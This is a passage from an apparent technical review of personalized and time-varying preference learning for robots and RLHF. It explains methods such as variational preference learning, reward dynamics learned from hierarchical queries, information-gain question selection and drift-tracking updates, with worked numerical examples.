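In the town-search experiments, the agents described each participant by a single weight. When the reward function is a neural network, the designer may not know in advance how people differ. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) learn these differences from the data. They give each user a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers, and train one reward network r(s, z) for all users. This reward replaces R in the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons.

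A second network, the encoder, takes a few of a user's answers and outputs a normal distribution over z. Both networks learn by variational inference, the method MAVRL uses for rewards. The training data must show which answers came from the same person, but need no other information about that person. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and a policy trained for many values of z can adapt to that user without further training.

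An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no z, so it fits one reward function to everyone's answers. If half the users want a bowl on the desk and half want it on the dining table, it averages the two preferences, and if most want the desk, it favors the desk. Poddar and colleagues tested both situations in simulation, with tasks such as guiding a robot through a maze to a preferred goal, placing a box and tidying a kitchen. Their method had higher success rates than models without a user variable. It also kept its advantage in a bowl-placing task with 100 simulated users, each with their own ranking of five locations.

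Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so different values of z can produce rewards of very different sizes. This disrupts the training of a policy that has to work for every z. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of a state with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other states in the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, and using it improved the maze policies.

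The choice of questions also matters, because asking about forks reveals nothing about z if everybody agrees on where they go. Choosing the questions expected to reveal the most about z gave the same performance with half as many questions. In a separate test on language-model preferences, the method still beat earlier ones when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong. When half were wrong, and the answers therefore carried no information, it did about as well as an ordinary model. Poddar and colleagues generated the users' preferences themselves because no large dataset of realistic, diverse preferences existed.

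*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later described training runs that failed because the reward network ignored z, a problem known as posterior collapse. The paper tests for this by reversing all of a user's answers to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gives these two users clearly different values of z, but a collapsed one does not. After a collapse, the robot has one reward function for everybody again, even though the encoder still outputs a distribution over z.

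*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that in two simulated environments, a humanoid and a kitchen robot, the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) still describes each user by a normal distribution, but computes it by multiplying the normal distributions obtained from single answers. The result is a precision-weighted average, so uncertain answers count for less, as in the example of the robot that hands people things.

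### A few rewards for many people

A separate policy for every user is hard to check before release. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of powered exoskeletons, which require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation in the United States. With their method, PREC, the company chooses a small number of groups, K. PREC then sorts users into these groups and learns one reward function and one policy for each.

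PREC first trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change after an action. This step uses everybody's recorded behaviours but none of their labels, so labelling errors cannot affect it. The resulting description of states and actions then stays fixed, and PREC alternates between two steps:

1. It calculates how well each group's reward function explains a user's "good" and "bad" labels, and assigns the user to the most probable group.
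2. It retrains each group's reward network on the labels of its members. Other users' labels also count, but with a weight of only 0.05, which keeps a group with few members from overfitting.

PREC uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a user belongs to each group, but then assigns the user to a single group and discards any remaining uncertainty. It also fits one reward function per group, without a posterior. It is therefore a simplified hierarchical model in which everyone in a group has the same preferences.

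Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. The 30 users were programs that weighed three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and each labelled 50 behaviours in the grouping test. A silhouette score, with a maximum of 1, measured how well the groups matched the users' true weights. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though that alternative was given the three true qualities.

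Kim and colleagues then measured how well the resulting policies served the users, with 50 or 100 labels per user. With three or five groups and no labelling errors, PREC achieved the highest average satisfaction on all four robots, and the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. The pattern largely held when errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC also did better than variational preference learning, but they had to adapt that method from comparisons to single labels and changed its encoder, so the result is weak evidence about the original version.

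The advantage of grouping depends on how much feedback each person gives. Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user on one of the robots. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC did substantially better overall than separate models for each user or one model for everybody. However, when labels were few, the single model did about as well as any method for the worst-off users. With 500 labels per user, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. Kim and colleagues argue that a company might still prefer groups, because separate models would require it to validate 30 policies instead of two, three or five.

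## Preferences that switch with the situation, and the questions that reveal them

A population prior prepares a robot for differences between people, but one person's preferences can also change from minute to minute. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver stuck behind a slow car. The driver grows impatient, cares more than usual about speed and less about keeping a safe distance, and makes manoeuvres that would normally be out of character. Another driver's behaviour caused this change, which may reverse as soon as the road clears, unlike changes that build up slowly over months.

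### Why a switch looks like noise

In an example from Basu and colleagues, a robot car is learning how its owner likes to drive. It asks whether the owner would rather slow down or close the gap when another car pushes in ahead. The owner chooses to slow down, but the sudden braking is frustrating, so the owner chooses to close the gap when a similar question comes up. Each answer makes sense under some reward function, but no single reward function favours both.

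A learner that assumes one reward function has to treat one of the answers as a mistake, as with the office manager whose choices on Monday and Tuesday cancelled out. Suppose the owner chooses to slow down with probability 0.9 in a cooperative mode and 0.1 in a competitive mode. If they spend half their time in each, they choose to slow down in half of all answers, and the robot concludes that they don't mind whether other cars merge. Repeating the question does not correct the error, because an indifferent owner would give the same mix of answers.

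### When comparisons can separate two sets of preferences

The robot could ask about more behaviours and try to fit a mixture, a model in which each answer comes from one of several reward functions with fixed probabilities. This can work only if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that no other mixture would produce the same answers with the same probabilities.

*MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on mixed preferences among users of language models, gives an example of a mixture that is not identifiable. In this mixture, half the answers come from someone who ranks four items A, B, C, D and half from someone who ranks them B, A, D, C. A second mixture is an equal mix of the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both mixtures, A beats B half the time, C beats D half the time, and A and B always beat C and D. The mixtures differ only in whether the person who puts A before B also puts C before D. No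 number of pairwise comparisons or rankings of three items can reveal this difference, because none of them involves all four items.

Comparisons can recover more than a single reward function, contrary to the earlier theoretical result that Basu and colleagues relied on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that comparisons almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models if there are at least five items. Counting equations shows why five is a plausible threshold. With n items, each model has n − 1 free scores, and the mixing proportion adds one more unknown, making 2n − 1 in total. Each pair of items gives one equation, so four items give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine unknowns. Enough equations do not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic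 geometry to complete the proof.

"Almost always" here means that the exceptions among the parameter settings together have zero volume. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls this generic identifiability and distinguishes it from strict identifiability, which requires a unique solution for every parameter setting. Zhang and colleagues proved the generic kind. They assumed that the learner knows the exact probability of every answer, as if it had unlimited data, and did not consider how many answers a real learner would need. More modes make the problem harder. In a synthetic test in *MoPLEx*, a learner that used only comparisons did no better than random guessing when there were three or four groups.

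Richer answers help because they show which preferences go together. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that a mixture of two Plackett–Luce models over four or more items is identifiable if people rank their top three, or just their top two if the learner also has pairwise comparisons. (The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices from the remaining items.) *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) applies this idea to robots that learn from several experts, and estimates each expert's reward weights and share of the data.

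A ranking captures one person's preferences in one mode, so it doesn't show what makes the person switch modes. Hierarchical queries are meant to reveal this.

### Modes, and a rule for moving between them

In Basu and colleagues' method, a hierarchical query opens with a short clip ξ₀ that sets the scene, such as another car cutting in. The person compares two ways the robot car could continue, then compares two continuations of the one they chose. Basu and colleagues assume that the opening clip resets the person's mode, so the mode left over from the previous query no longer matters, and that the mode stays the same during each comparison.

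Each mode m has its own reward weights wₘ, and the reward of a clip ξ in that mode is wₘ·φ(ξ). The person chooses between two clips by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, using the weights of their current mode.

A second set of weights, vₘ, governs the switching. The number vₘ·φ(ξ), which Basu and colleagues call the mode utility, expresses how well mode m would have suited the person during the clip they have just seen. For example, a calm driver whom somebody cuts off may think that an aggressive driver would have kept a shorter gap and left no room. This makes the aggressive mode more attractive. The probability of moving from mode m to mode m′ after clip ξ is

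P(m′ | m, ξ) = G(m, m′) · exp(vₘ′·φ(ξ)) / Σ G(m, n) · exp(vₙ·φ(ξ)), summing over every mode n

The designer supplies the matrix G, which describes how readily people move between modes when the clip favours none of them. If all its entries are equal, any switch is possible and only the clip matters. If G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the person never leaves their first mode. For modes with a natural order, such as defensive, neutral and offensive, the designer can allow moves only between neighbours. G also sets the probability of starting in each mode, which equals the long-run share of time that somebody following G alone would spend in that mode.

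An example with invented numbers shows how G and the clip combine. Suppose a car has just cut in front of a driver, and the mode utility of "competitive" is now 1 higher than that of "cooperative". If the entries in G are equal, the driver becomes competitive with probability e / (1 + e) = 0.731, whatever their previous mode. If G instead gives every mode a 0.9 chance of continuing, the previous mode matters. A cooperative driver then becomes competitive with probability 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232, while a driver who was already competitive remains so with probability 0.961.

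The pair (w, v) is the driver's reward dynamics, and the robot keeps a probability distribution over it, starting from a uniform prior.

### Adding up the possible moods

The robot sees the answers but not the modes. As in Cundy and Filan's model of the taxi driver with hidden routines, the likelihood adds up every hidden sequence that could have led to what the robot saw. For a query with two comparisons and answers a₁ and a₂,

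P(a₁, a₂ | w, v) = Σ P(m₀) · P(m₁ | m₀, ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m₁) · P(m₂ | m₁, ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m₂)

The sum is over all possible values of the modes m₀, m₁ and m₂, and ξ₁ is the clip the person chose in the first comparison. If each mode can take two values, the sum has eight terms.

For their experiments, Basu and colleagues used two modes and a matrix G in which all entries were ½. This simplifies the formula a good deal. The previous mode drops out of the transition rule, leaving

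P(mode 1 | ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v₁ − v₂)·φ(ξ)))

which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between v₁ and v₂ matters, so the robot learns that difference instead of both sets of weights. The sum over modes also splits into two factors, one for each answer:

P(a₁, a₂ | w, v) = [Σ P(m₁ | ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m₁)] × [Σ P(m₂ | ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m₂)]

In this simplified version, a driver's mood during one comparison does not directly affect their mood during the next. A frustrated driver can stay frustrated for the second comparison only if something in the clip they chose would frustrate anyone with the same weights. This loses an advantage of the full model, where moods can persist and two answers given in the same mood would reveal which preferences go together, as a ranking does.

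It still has a way to separate the modes, because the opening clip changes how often each one occurs. Suppose the owner from the earlier example is cooperative with probability 0.8 after a polite manoeuvre by the other car and 0.2 after a rude one. They then choose to slow down with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 after the polite manoeuvre

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 after the rude one

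A single reward function assigns the same pair of clips the same probability whatever came before. If the owner chooses to slow down after a polite manoeuvre and to close the gap after a rude one, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, or 0.25 for both together. The switching model gives both together a probability of 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.548, so each such pair of answers multiplies the odds in favour of switching by about 2.2. A single comparison that didn't record the opening would average the two situations and lose this evidence.

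Swapping the labels of the two modes in both w and v leaves every probability unchanged, so no data can remove the ambiguity about which label belongs to which mode. Statisticians call this label switching. It gives the posterior two mirror-image peaks, and averaging over both would give each mode the same blend of cooperative and competitive weights. Basu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the first component of v₁ to be larger than that of v₂, a type of constraint they take from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016). The constraint works less well when the modes hardly differ in that component, because noise can then push samples across the boundary.

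### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask only a few questions should choose them carefully. Basu and colleagues used volume removal, the same approach that Sadigh and colleagues had applied to single comparisons. After an update by Bayes' rule, but before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, their total has shrunk, and the amount lost is the volume removed. If P(a) is the probability of answer a averaged over the robot's current beliefs, the expected loss is

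1 − Σ P(a)², summing over the possible answers

The robot picks the question for which this is largest. Since the formula contains only the average probabilities, it favours any question whose answer the robot cannot predict. The robot may not know what the person wants, which is worth finding out, or the person may have no preference between the two clips.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options always achieves the maximum. They recommend information gain instead:

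information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function, and it is high when the person would find the question hard.

The following table compares the two criteria when the robot has two equally probable hypotheses about a driver.

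| Question | P(first clip) if cooperative | P(first clip) if competitive | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Clear to everyone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.714 bits |
| Clear only to cooperative drivers | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.482 | 0.572 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless first question the same score as the excellent second one, and a higher score than the third, which would teach the robot a good deal. Information gain ranks the second question highest, then the third, then the first.

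Identical clips are an extreme case, but nearly identical ones cause trouble in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that believes its user's preferred speed lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half, though nobody could see the difference. They note that the method has still worked well in earlier studies because the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, which tends to be more informative than the true maximum.

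*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports tests in which real users answered 15 questions chosen by each method. The tasks included a simulated car and a physical Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. With information gain, the robot learned significantly faster, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. They also add a stopping rule for when each question has a cost in the same units as information. The robot should stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify its cost.

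The weakness of volume removal also affects hierarchical queries. Two comparisons have four possible pairs of answers. If each comparison shows two identical clips, every pair of answers has a probability of ¼ in any mode, which gives the formula its maximum value. Basu and colleagues chose from a database of randomly generated queries, which makes exact duplicates unlikely, but near-ties could still score highly. In his thesis, Bıyık uses information gain to choose rankings that separate several reward functions, but still uses volume removal to choose hierarchical queries.

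### Tests of reward dynamics

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers. Five features described each clip: speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the road's edges, to the centre of a lane and to other cars. They measured success by the cosine between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Each condition had five simulated drivers with different true weights.

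The first test used arbitrary feature values instead of driving clips, and the simulated drivers always took the more probable option, both when switching modes and when answering. The robot recovered the weights of both modes and the switching weights. In the second test, the robot picked its questions from a database of 10,000 hierarchical queries. It learned one mode's weights, w₂, faster when it chose questions by volume removal than when it chose them at random.

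Basu and colleagues then made the simulated drivers answer with the randomness that the model assumes. The robot still learned all three sets of weights, but the switching weights took longest. The published chart covers 2,000 queries, or 4,000 comparisons, far more than anyone would answer in practice. In another test, which varied how often each mode occurred, the robot learned a mode's weights faster when the driver spent 60% of the time in that mode than when the driver spent 39%, although it was never told which mode the driver was in.

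Basu and colleagues then ran a study with ten people. They used 50 hierarchical queries to learn a general set of reward dynamics, which served as the prior for each participant, so the robot began with a reasonable idea of legal driving. After learning each person's weights, they showed the person an opening clip followed by five continuations. Two continuations were optimal for the learned weights w₁ and w₂, two for randomly altered versions of those weights, and one for weights that were close to random. Participants rated each continuation on a seven-point scale for how much they would like to ride in the car.

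The clips based on the learned weights were rated highest, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers limited alterations that would have sent the car off the road or into other vehicles, which made the comparison with the altered versions fair. The learned weights therefore capture something about how people like to be driven, beyond a wish to avoid crashes.

Evidence for modes was much weaker. The average rewards under w₁ and w₂ differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the participant. Participants sometimes gave the higher rating to the clip based on w₁ and sometimes to the one based on w₂, but this did not depend significantly on their mode. When the two reward functions are this similar, the rule for switching between them has little effect on what the robot does.

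Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. Legal driving takes up a very small part of the space of possible reward functions, so most of the queries went towards finding that part, and the robot would have needed many more to tell two modes apart within it. They also doubt that their simulator was realistic enough to make anybody angry or frustrated. The shared prior may also have pulled everyone's weights towards the same values, as the prior did in the example of the unusual user.

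These explanations are plausible, but the study's results can't distinguish them from the simpler one that most participants had only one set of preferences. The study also did not include a robot that had learned a single reward function from the same people. Such a robot might have received equally good ratings, given how little w₁ and w₂ differed. Basu and colleagues set out to show that reward dynamics match people's preferences better than a fixed reward function, but they did not make that comparison in either the simulations or the study. They also acknowledge that they haven't proved their model is identifiable, and suggest testing it on tasks where the acceptable behaviours vary more than in traffic.

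### Starting from what people say

Needing thousands of comparisons is a problem for any method that learns reward weights from them, and several later methods try to learn more from each question. The next three learn one fixed reward function, so they do not handle switching preferences, but a robot that learns reward dynamics could use their techniques.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) lets people begin by describing what they want. Someone might tell a route planner that the family is coming on a weekend drive, so the route should be safe and scenic, and that there is no hurry. A large language model uses this description to propose several sets of weights for named concepts such as safety, scenery and time. The prior then gives more probability to weights close to these proposals. MAPLE updates this prior from comparisons, using the usual Bradley–Terry model.

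In a route-planning test based on real road maps, MAPLE predicted a simulated user's choices with 85% accuracy after five answers, compared with 79% for a Bayesian method that used comparisons alone. The gap closed as the number of answers grew. In a simulated household task, the figures were 92% and 82%. MAPLE achieved both results with a small language model running on a single computer. Larger models did slightly better on the route task but not on the household task. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, misread some household instructions so badly that the resulting plans were worse than those learned from comparisons alone.

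MAPLE also asks the language model which questions the person will be able to answer. It ranks the candidate questions by the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over the robot's hypotheses, then goes down the list and asks the person the first one the language model approves. This score has the same flaw as volume removal, but worse. In the table of driving questions, the identical clips would score 0.5, the third question 0.105 and the excellent second question only 0.05.

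The simulated user in the routing test could answer about 64% of all possible questions, but only 43% of those the score selected. With the language model as a filter, this rose to 58%. Mahmud and colleagues proved that, with a long enough list of candidate questions, the filter helps only if the share of good questions it lets through and the share of bad ones it rejects add up to more than 1. Their small model did not meet this condition, so they used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the filter. All the users were programs, and Mahmud and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

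### Questions that show progress

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric description of a drawback of information gain. The robot is most uncertain which option a person will choose when its current estimate gives all the options the same reward. The options should also be easy to tell apart, so the most informative questions contain behaviours that differ widely in ways the estimate considers unimportant. Once the estimate is nearly right, such behaviours are all mediocre, so the person teaching the robot keeps seeing uninspiring options even as its model improves.

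Their method, CMA-ES-IG, combines the idea with CMA-ES, a search procedure that keeps a normal distribution over behaviours and draws candidates from it. After the person ranks a few candidates, the search moves the centre of the distribution towards the ones they liked and widens it in promising directions. Used alone, CMA-ES tends to offer options that look too similar. CMA-ES-IG therefore draws many candidates, groups them into one cluster for each option the person will rank, and shows the centre of each cluster. It also updates a Bayesian estimate of the person's reward weights after every ranking.

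Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each gave 30 rankings of four behaviours. They measured the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights and averaged it over the whole session.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

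Information gain is the better choice for a robot with a handful of features, such as the five in the driving experiment, and CMA-ES-IG is better for a robot with many. The behaviours that CMA-ES-IG offered earned more reward on average at every number of features tested. It was also much faster. With 32 features, it took about 5 milliseconds to prepare a question, while information gain took over 6 seconds.

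Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG learned to within 0.03 of the alternatives' accuracy in four more realistic simulations with four features each. Their published averages show a larger gap for choosing a robot's voice, where the cosine was 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.852 for information gain.

Fourteen people then taught two physical robots, an arm that handed them objects and a small tabletop robot that expressed emotions through gestures. Participants felt that the robot adapted to them more under CMA-ES-IG than under information gain (5.18 against 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 8), and they found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than plain CMA-ES. When they ranked the three methods, CMA-ES-IG came first on average and information gain last. The participants were university students, and the robots chose from behaviours that were already competent, so nobody experienced failed handovers.

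A robot needs many answers to tell a person's modes apart, and people stay willing to answer when the options they see keep improving. But a search that moves towards whatever the person ranked highest will mostly show behaviours that suit their current mode, and may collect little evidence about the others. Dennler and colleagues did not test users whose preferences switched.

### Questions about what the person neglected

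*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different reason for inconsistent feedback. A person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop may concentrate on the laptop and pay little attention to how close the mug comes to somebody sitting nearby. A Bayesian learner that assumes the demonstrations reflect all of the person's preferences becomes confident in a wrong weight for distance to people, then uses its first few comparisons to correct it.

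Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to sort features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant, based on how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. They then rebuild the prior by keeping what the robot learned about well-taught features, starting again from a flat prior for neglected features, and assuming weights close to zero for irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. Almost all the uncertainty is now in the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule leads the robot to ask about them without further instructions.

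With each question, the robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it. The likelihood accounts for this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient. The robot sets the coefficient to zero for every feature it has not mentioned, assuming the person ignores those features when answering.

In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues measured the quality of the behaviours the robot would choose with its learned weights. The rebuilt prior improved this quality by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task with two neglected features. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, explanations made performance rise quickly and then fall as the questions continued. The answers taught the robot only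 about that feature, not how to balance it against the others.

A study with 12 people found that the rebuilt prior and the explanations each significantly improved learning, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer and less tiring, but did not significantly prefer them overall. Some disliked judging one feature without weighing it against the rest. Merker and colleagues told participants what the task required and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study tested how well the questions work given a correct diagnosis, but not the diagnosis itself.

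Switching preferences can mislead that diagnosis. If a driver keeps a long gap when calm and a short one when rushed, the gap will vary a lot across demonstrations, much as it would if the driver had paid no attention to it. A robot that mistook this variation for inattention would erase what it had learned about the gap and ask the driver to concentrate on it. The answers would then reflect whatever mode the driver was in at the time. To tell the two cases apart, the robot would have to check whether the gap varies with what other cars have just done, as the model of Basu and colleagues allows. An inattentive driver should keep short gaps about as often after another car's polite manoeuvre as after a rude one.

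## Preferences that drift over time

Some changes in a person build up over weeks and do not reverse, unlike a driver's brief impatience behind a slow car. For example, an office manager may get used to a delivery robot and stop caring how much room it leaves, or someone with a new exoskeleton may learn to walk in it. The standard Bayesian update adapts slowly to such changes because it weights a person's oldest answers as heavily as their newest.

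### How old answers hold the robot back

The delay is easy to count in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In the corridor example, each answer multiplies or divides the odds for "keep well clear of people" by e, which raises or lowers the log-odds by 1. If the manager chooses the wide arc 20 times and then changes her mind, the log-odds start at 20, and she has to choose the quick pass 20 times before the robot returns to even odds.

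The robot in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) updates its beliefs in this standard way. It also applies each answer to similar tasks later in the sequence, so an outdated answer would mislead it in all of them.

A robot can forget by shrinking the old log-odds L before each update:

L ← 0.9·L + 1 if she chooses the arc

L ← 0.9·L − 1 if she chooses the quick pass

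After 20 choices of the arc, L is 8.8, and six choices of the quick pass then bring it just below zero. L can never exceed 10, because at 10 the shrinking removes the 1 that the next answer adds. Seven contrary answers in a row are therefore always enough to bring L below zero, however long the history.

The ceiling hardly matters if the manager is perfectly consistent, since log-odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 0.99995. Real answers vary more. With β = 1, a manager who wants clearance chooses the arc only 73.1% of the time. A standard robot's log-odds then grow without limit, by 0.46 per answer on average, while the forgetting robot's stay around 4.6 and typically vary by about 2 in either direction. A robot that forgets quickly is more easily misled by a few careless answers.

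### Three kinds of update

Recency weighting gives each answer cᵢ a weight ωᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses it as a power:

P(R | c₁, …, cₜ) ∝ P₀(R) · Π P(cᵢ | R)^ωᵢ

If ωᵢ = 0.9^(t−i) and the starting odds are even, this is the same as the shrinking rule. A sliding window instead gives the last ten answers a weight of 1 and all earlier ones a weight of 0. In both cases the prior P₀ keeps its full weight, so a robot that started from other people's preferences falls back on them as the weights on this person's answers fall.

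A change-point model assumes that preferences stay fixed for a while and then jump. In a simple version, the person's reward function is replaced by a new draw from the prior with probability h before each answer, so the robot first mixes some of the prior back in:

P(R before the next answer) = (1 − h) · P(R | answers so far) + h · P₀(R)

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. The table below compares the rules on the manager's 20 choices of the arc, starting from even odds.

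| Rule | Log-odds after 20 choices of the arc | Contrary answers needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 20 | 20 |
| Old log-odds multiplied by 0.9 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Last ten answers only | 10 | 5 |
| Change-point model, h = 0.05 | 4.2 | 3 |

The faster rules produce more false alarms. Starting from any given question, a manager who still wants clearance gives three contrary answers in a row about 2% of the time, and six in a row about 0.04% of the time.

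The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, suits weights that change gradually. It keeps an estimate ŵ and a variance v. If the weight drifts between readings with variance M, and each reading x has noise variance N, the update is

v ← v + M

K = v / (v + N)

ŵ ← ŵ + K·(x − ŵ)

v ← (1 − K)·v

The gain K determines how far one reading moves the estimate. The home robot from the section on population priors has N = 4 and a prior variance of 1. With M = 0, its gain falls to 0.04 after 20 readings, and it then needs 24 more to move halfway to a new value. With M = 0.2, the gain settles at 0.2 and four readings are enough. But the robot then stays less certain about people who never change. The standard deviation of its estimate levels off at 0.89, whereas with M = 0 it falls to 0.41 after 20 readings.

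### Uncertainty in learning from corrections

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, applied this filter to human corrections of a robot's path. The reading is the features of the corrected path, which the robot compares with those of the path it had planned. K becomes a matrix, so one correction can change an uncertain weight a lot and a well-known one very little. The earlier rule they improved on, the preference perceptron, uses a single step size for all the weights and doesn't track uncertainty.

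In their example, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop, and the new path also happens to avoid a nearby table. A robot using the perceptron concludes that it should avoid both. With the filter, the robot can be sure about the laptop but unsure about the table. While the person is still teaching, it can choose a starting position or virtual scene in which the next correction will reveal more about the table. Once it works alone, it can consider weights one standard deviation to either side of its estimate and plan for the worst of them, which here keeps it away from the table.

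Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on a simulated person in 48 arrangements of start, laptop and table. The simulated person moved only the worst point of each path towards where it should have been, which violated the filter's assumptions about noise. The filter still learned faster than the perceptron. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly.

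However, the simulated person's true weights never changed, so these results provide little evidence about tracking drift. Losey and O'Malley included M for people who do not know exactly what they want and whose preferences are therefore "noisily constant". This is a milder problem than a lasting change of mind.

Another limitation of the filter is that it does not become less confident when preferences jump. The formulas for v do not include the reading x, so the robot is as confident after a correction that strongly contradicts its earlier beliefs as after one that confirms them.

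### Forgetting only what has changed

The rules above also discount old answers too broadly. If a manager starts to want faster deliveries but still cares as much about spilled coffee, a robot that discounts all her old answers has to relearn her preference about spills. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses both problems for systems that choose among language-model responses. A neural network predicts how much a user will like each response, and a matrix records how much evidence the system has in each direction of the network's feature space.

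Ordinarily, every observation reduces the uncertainty in this matrix for good. PEARL also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

average ← 0.3 · average + 0.7 · |latest error|

When an error exceeds the previous average, PEARL restores uncertainty in proportion to the squared error, but only along the feature direction where the error occurred and never above the starting level. Greater uncertainty makes the system try other responses, and regular retraining on recent data corrects the predictions.

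The tests used ratings from 1,500 people, to which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy added artificial changes in preference. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the response predicted to be best, and between 3 and 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. When preferences stayed the same, it did about as well as always choosing the response predicted to be best. Nobody has shown the same gain on a robot, where each trial takes longer and a bad one may hurt somebody. PEARL also has no full posterior over reward functions, although its matrix serves much the same purpose as the variance in a Kalman filter.

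### When the response drifts and the reward does not

Someone wearing an exoskeleton for the first time walks stiffly and may prefer weak assistance. Hours later, the same person has learned to use it and prefers strong assistance. A robot that had learned a reward for each assistance setting would infer that the person's wishes had changed. But the person may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as to walk with little effort, and needed practice before the stronger setting provided it.

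Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, separate these two explanations with two models. A forward model predicts the measured outcomes, such as energy use, that a setting will produce in this person. An inverse model learns a reward function over those outcomes from comparisons. Motor learning changes only the forward model. The robot can therefore discount old measurements of the person's responses and still give every old comparison full weight, because each comparison refers to the outcomes measured at the time.

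To decide how fast to discount, the robot estimates how far the person's adaptation had progressed at query number c:

a(c) = 1 − exp(−c / T)

At query t, a measurement from query i then gets the weight

ω = exp(−[a(i) − a(t)]² / (2b²))

subject to a small minimum. The robot selects T, the pace of adaptation, and b, the width of its memory, by checking which values best predict measurements it has held back. With T = 67 and b = 0.1, for example, a measurement made 100 queries ago has a weight of 0.22 at query 200 and 0.996 at query 400. By then the person has almost stopped adapting, and there is no longer much reason to forget.

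In simulation, the learned schedule did nearly as well as one based on the person's true rate of adaptation. It predicted late outcomes better than a model that weighted all measurements equally, but measurement noise kept the differences modest. The simulated adaptation also followed the exponential curve that the weights assume.

Park and Collins also use the two models to choose the questions. Their method runs the setting expected to remove the most uncertainty about preferences that are still too close to call, allowing for the chance that the setting won't produce the predicted outcome. With outcomes measured in eight dimensions, it needed 413 queries to reduce errors in predicted preferences to 10%, compared with 563 for ordinary information gain and 958 for random settings. At their assumed two minutes per query, 413 queries would still take nearly 14 hours. About 50 queries were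 enough when the test left out close calls.

The separation works only if the measured outcomes include what the person cares about. When Park and Collins removed relevant outcomes from the inverse model, its errors rose sharply, but adding irrelevant ones did little harm. They have not yet tested the method on people. The reward function also stayed fixed in every simulation. If the person also came to value comfort over speed, the inverse model would need its own forgetting rule.

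### People who are still learning

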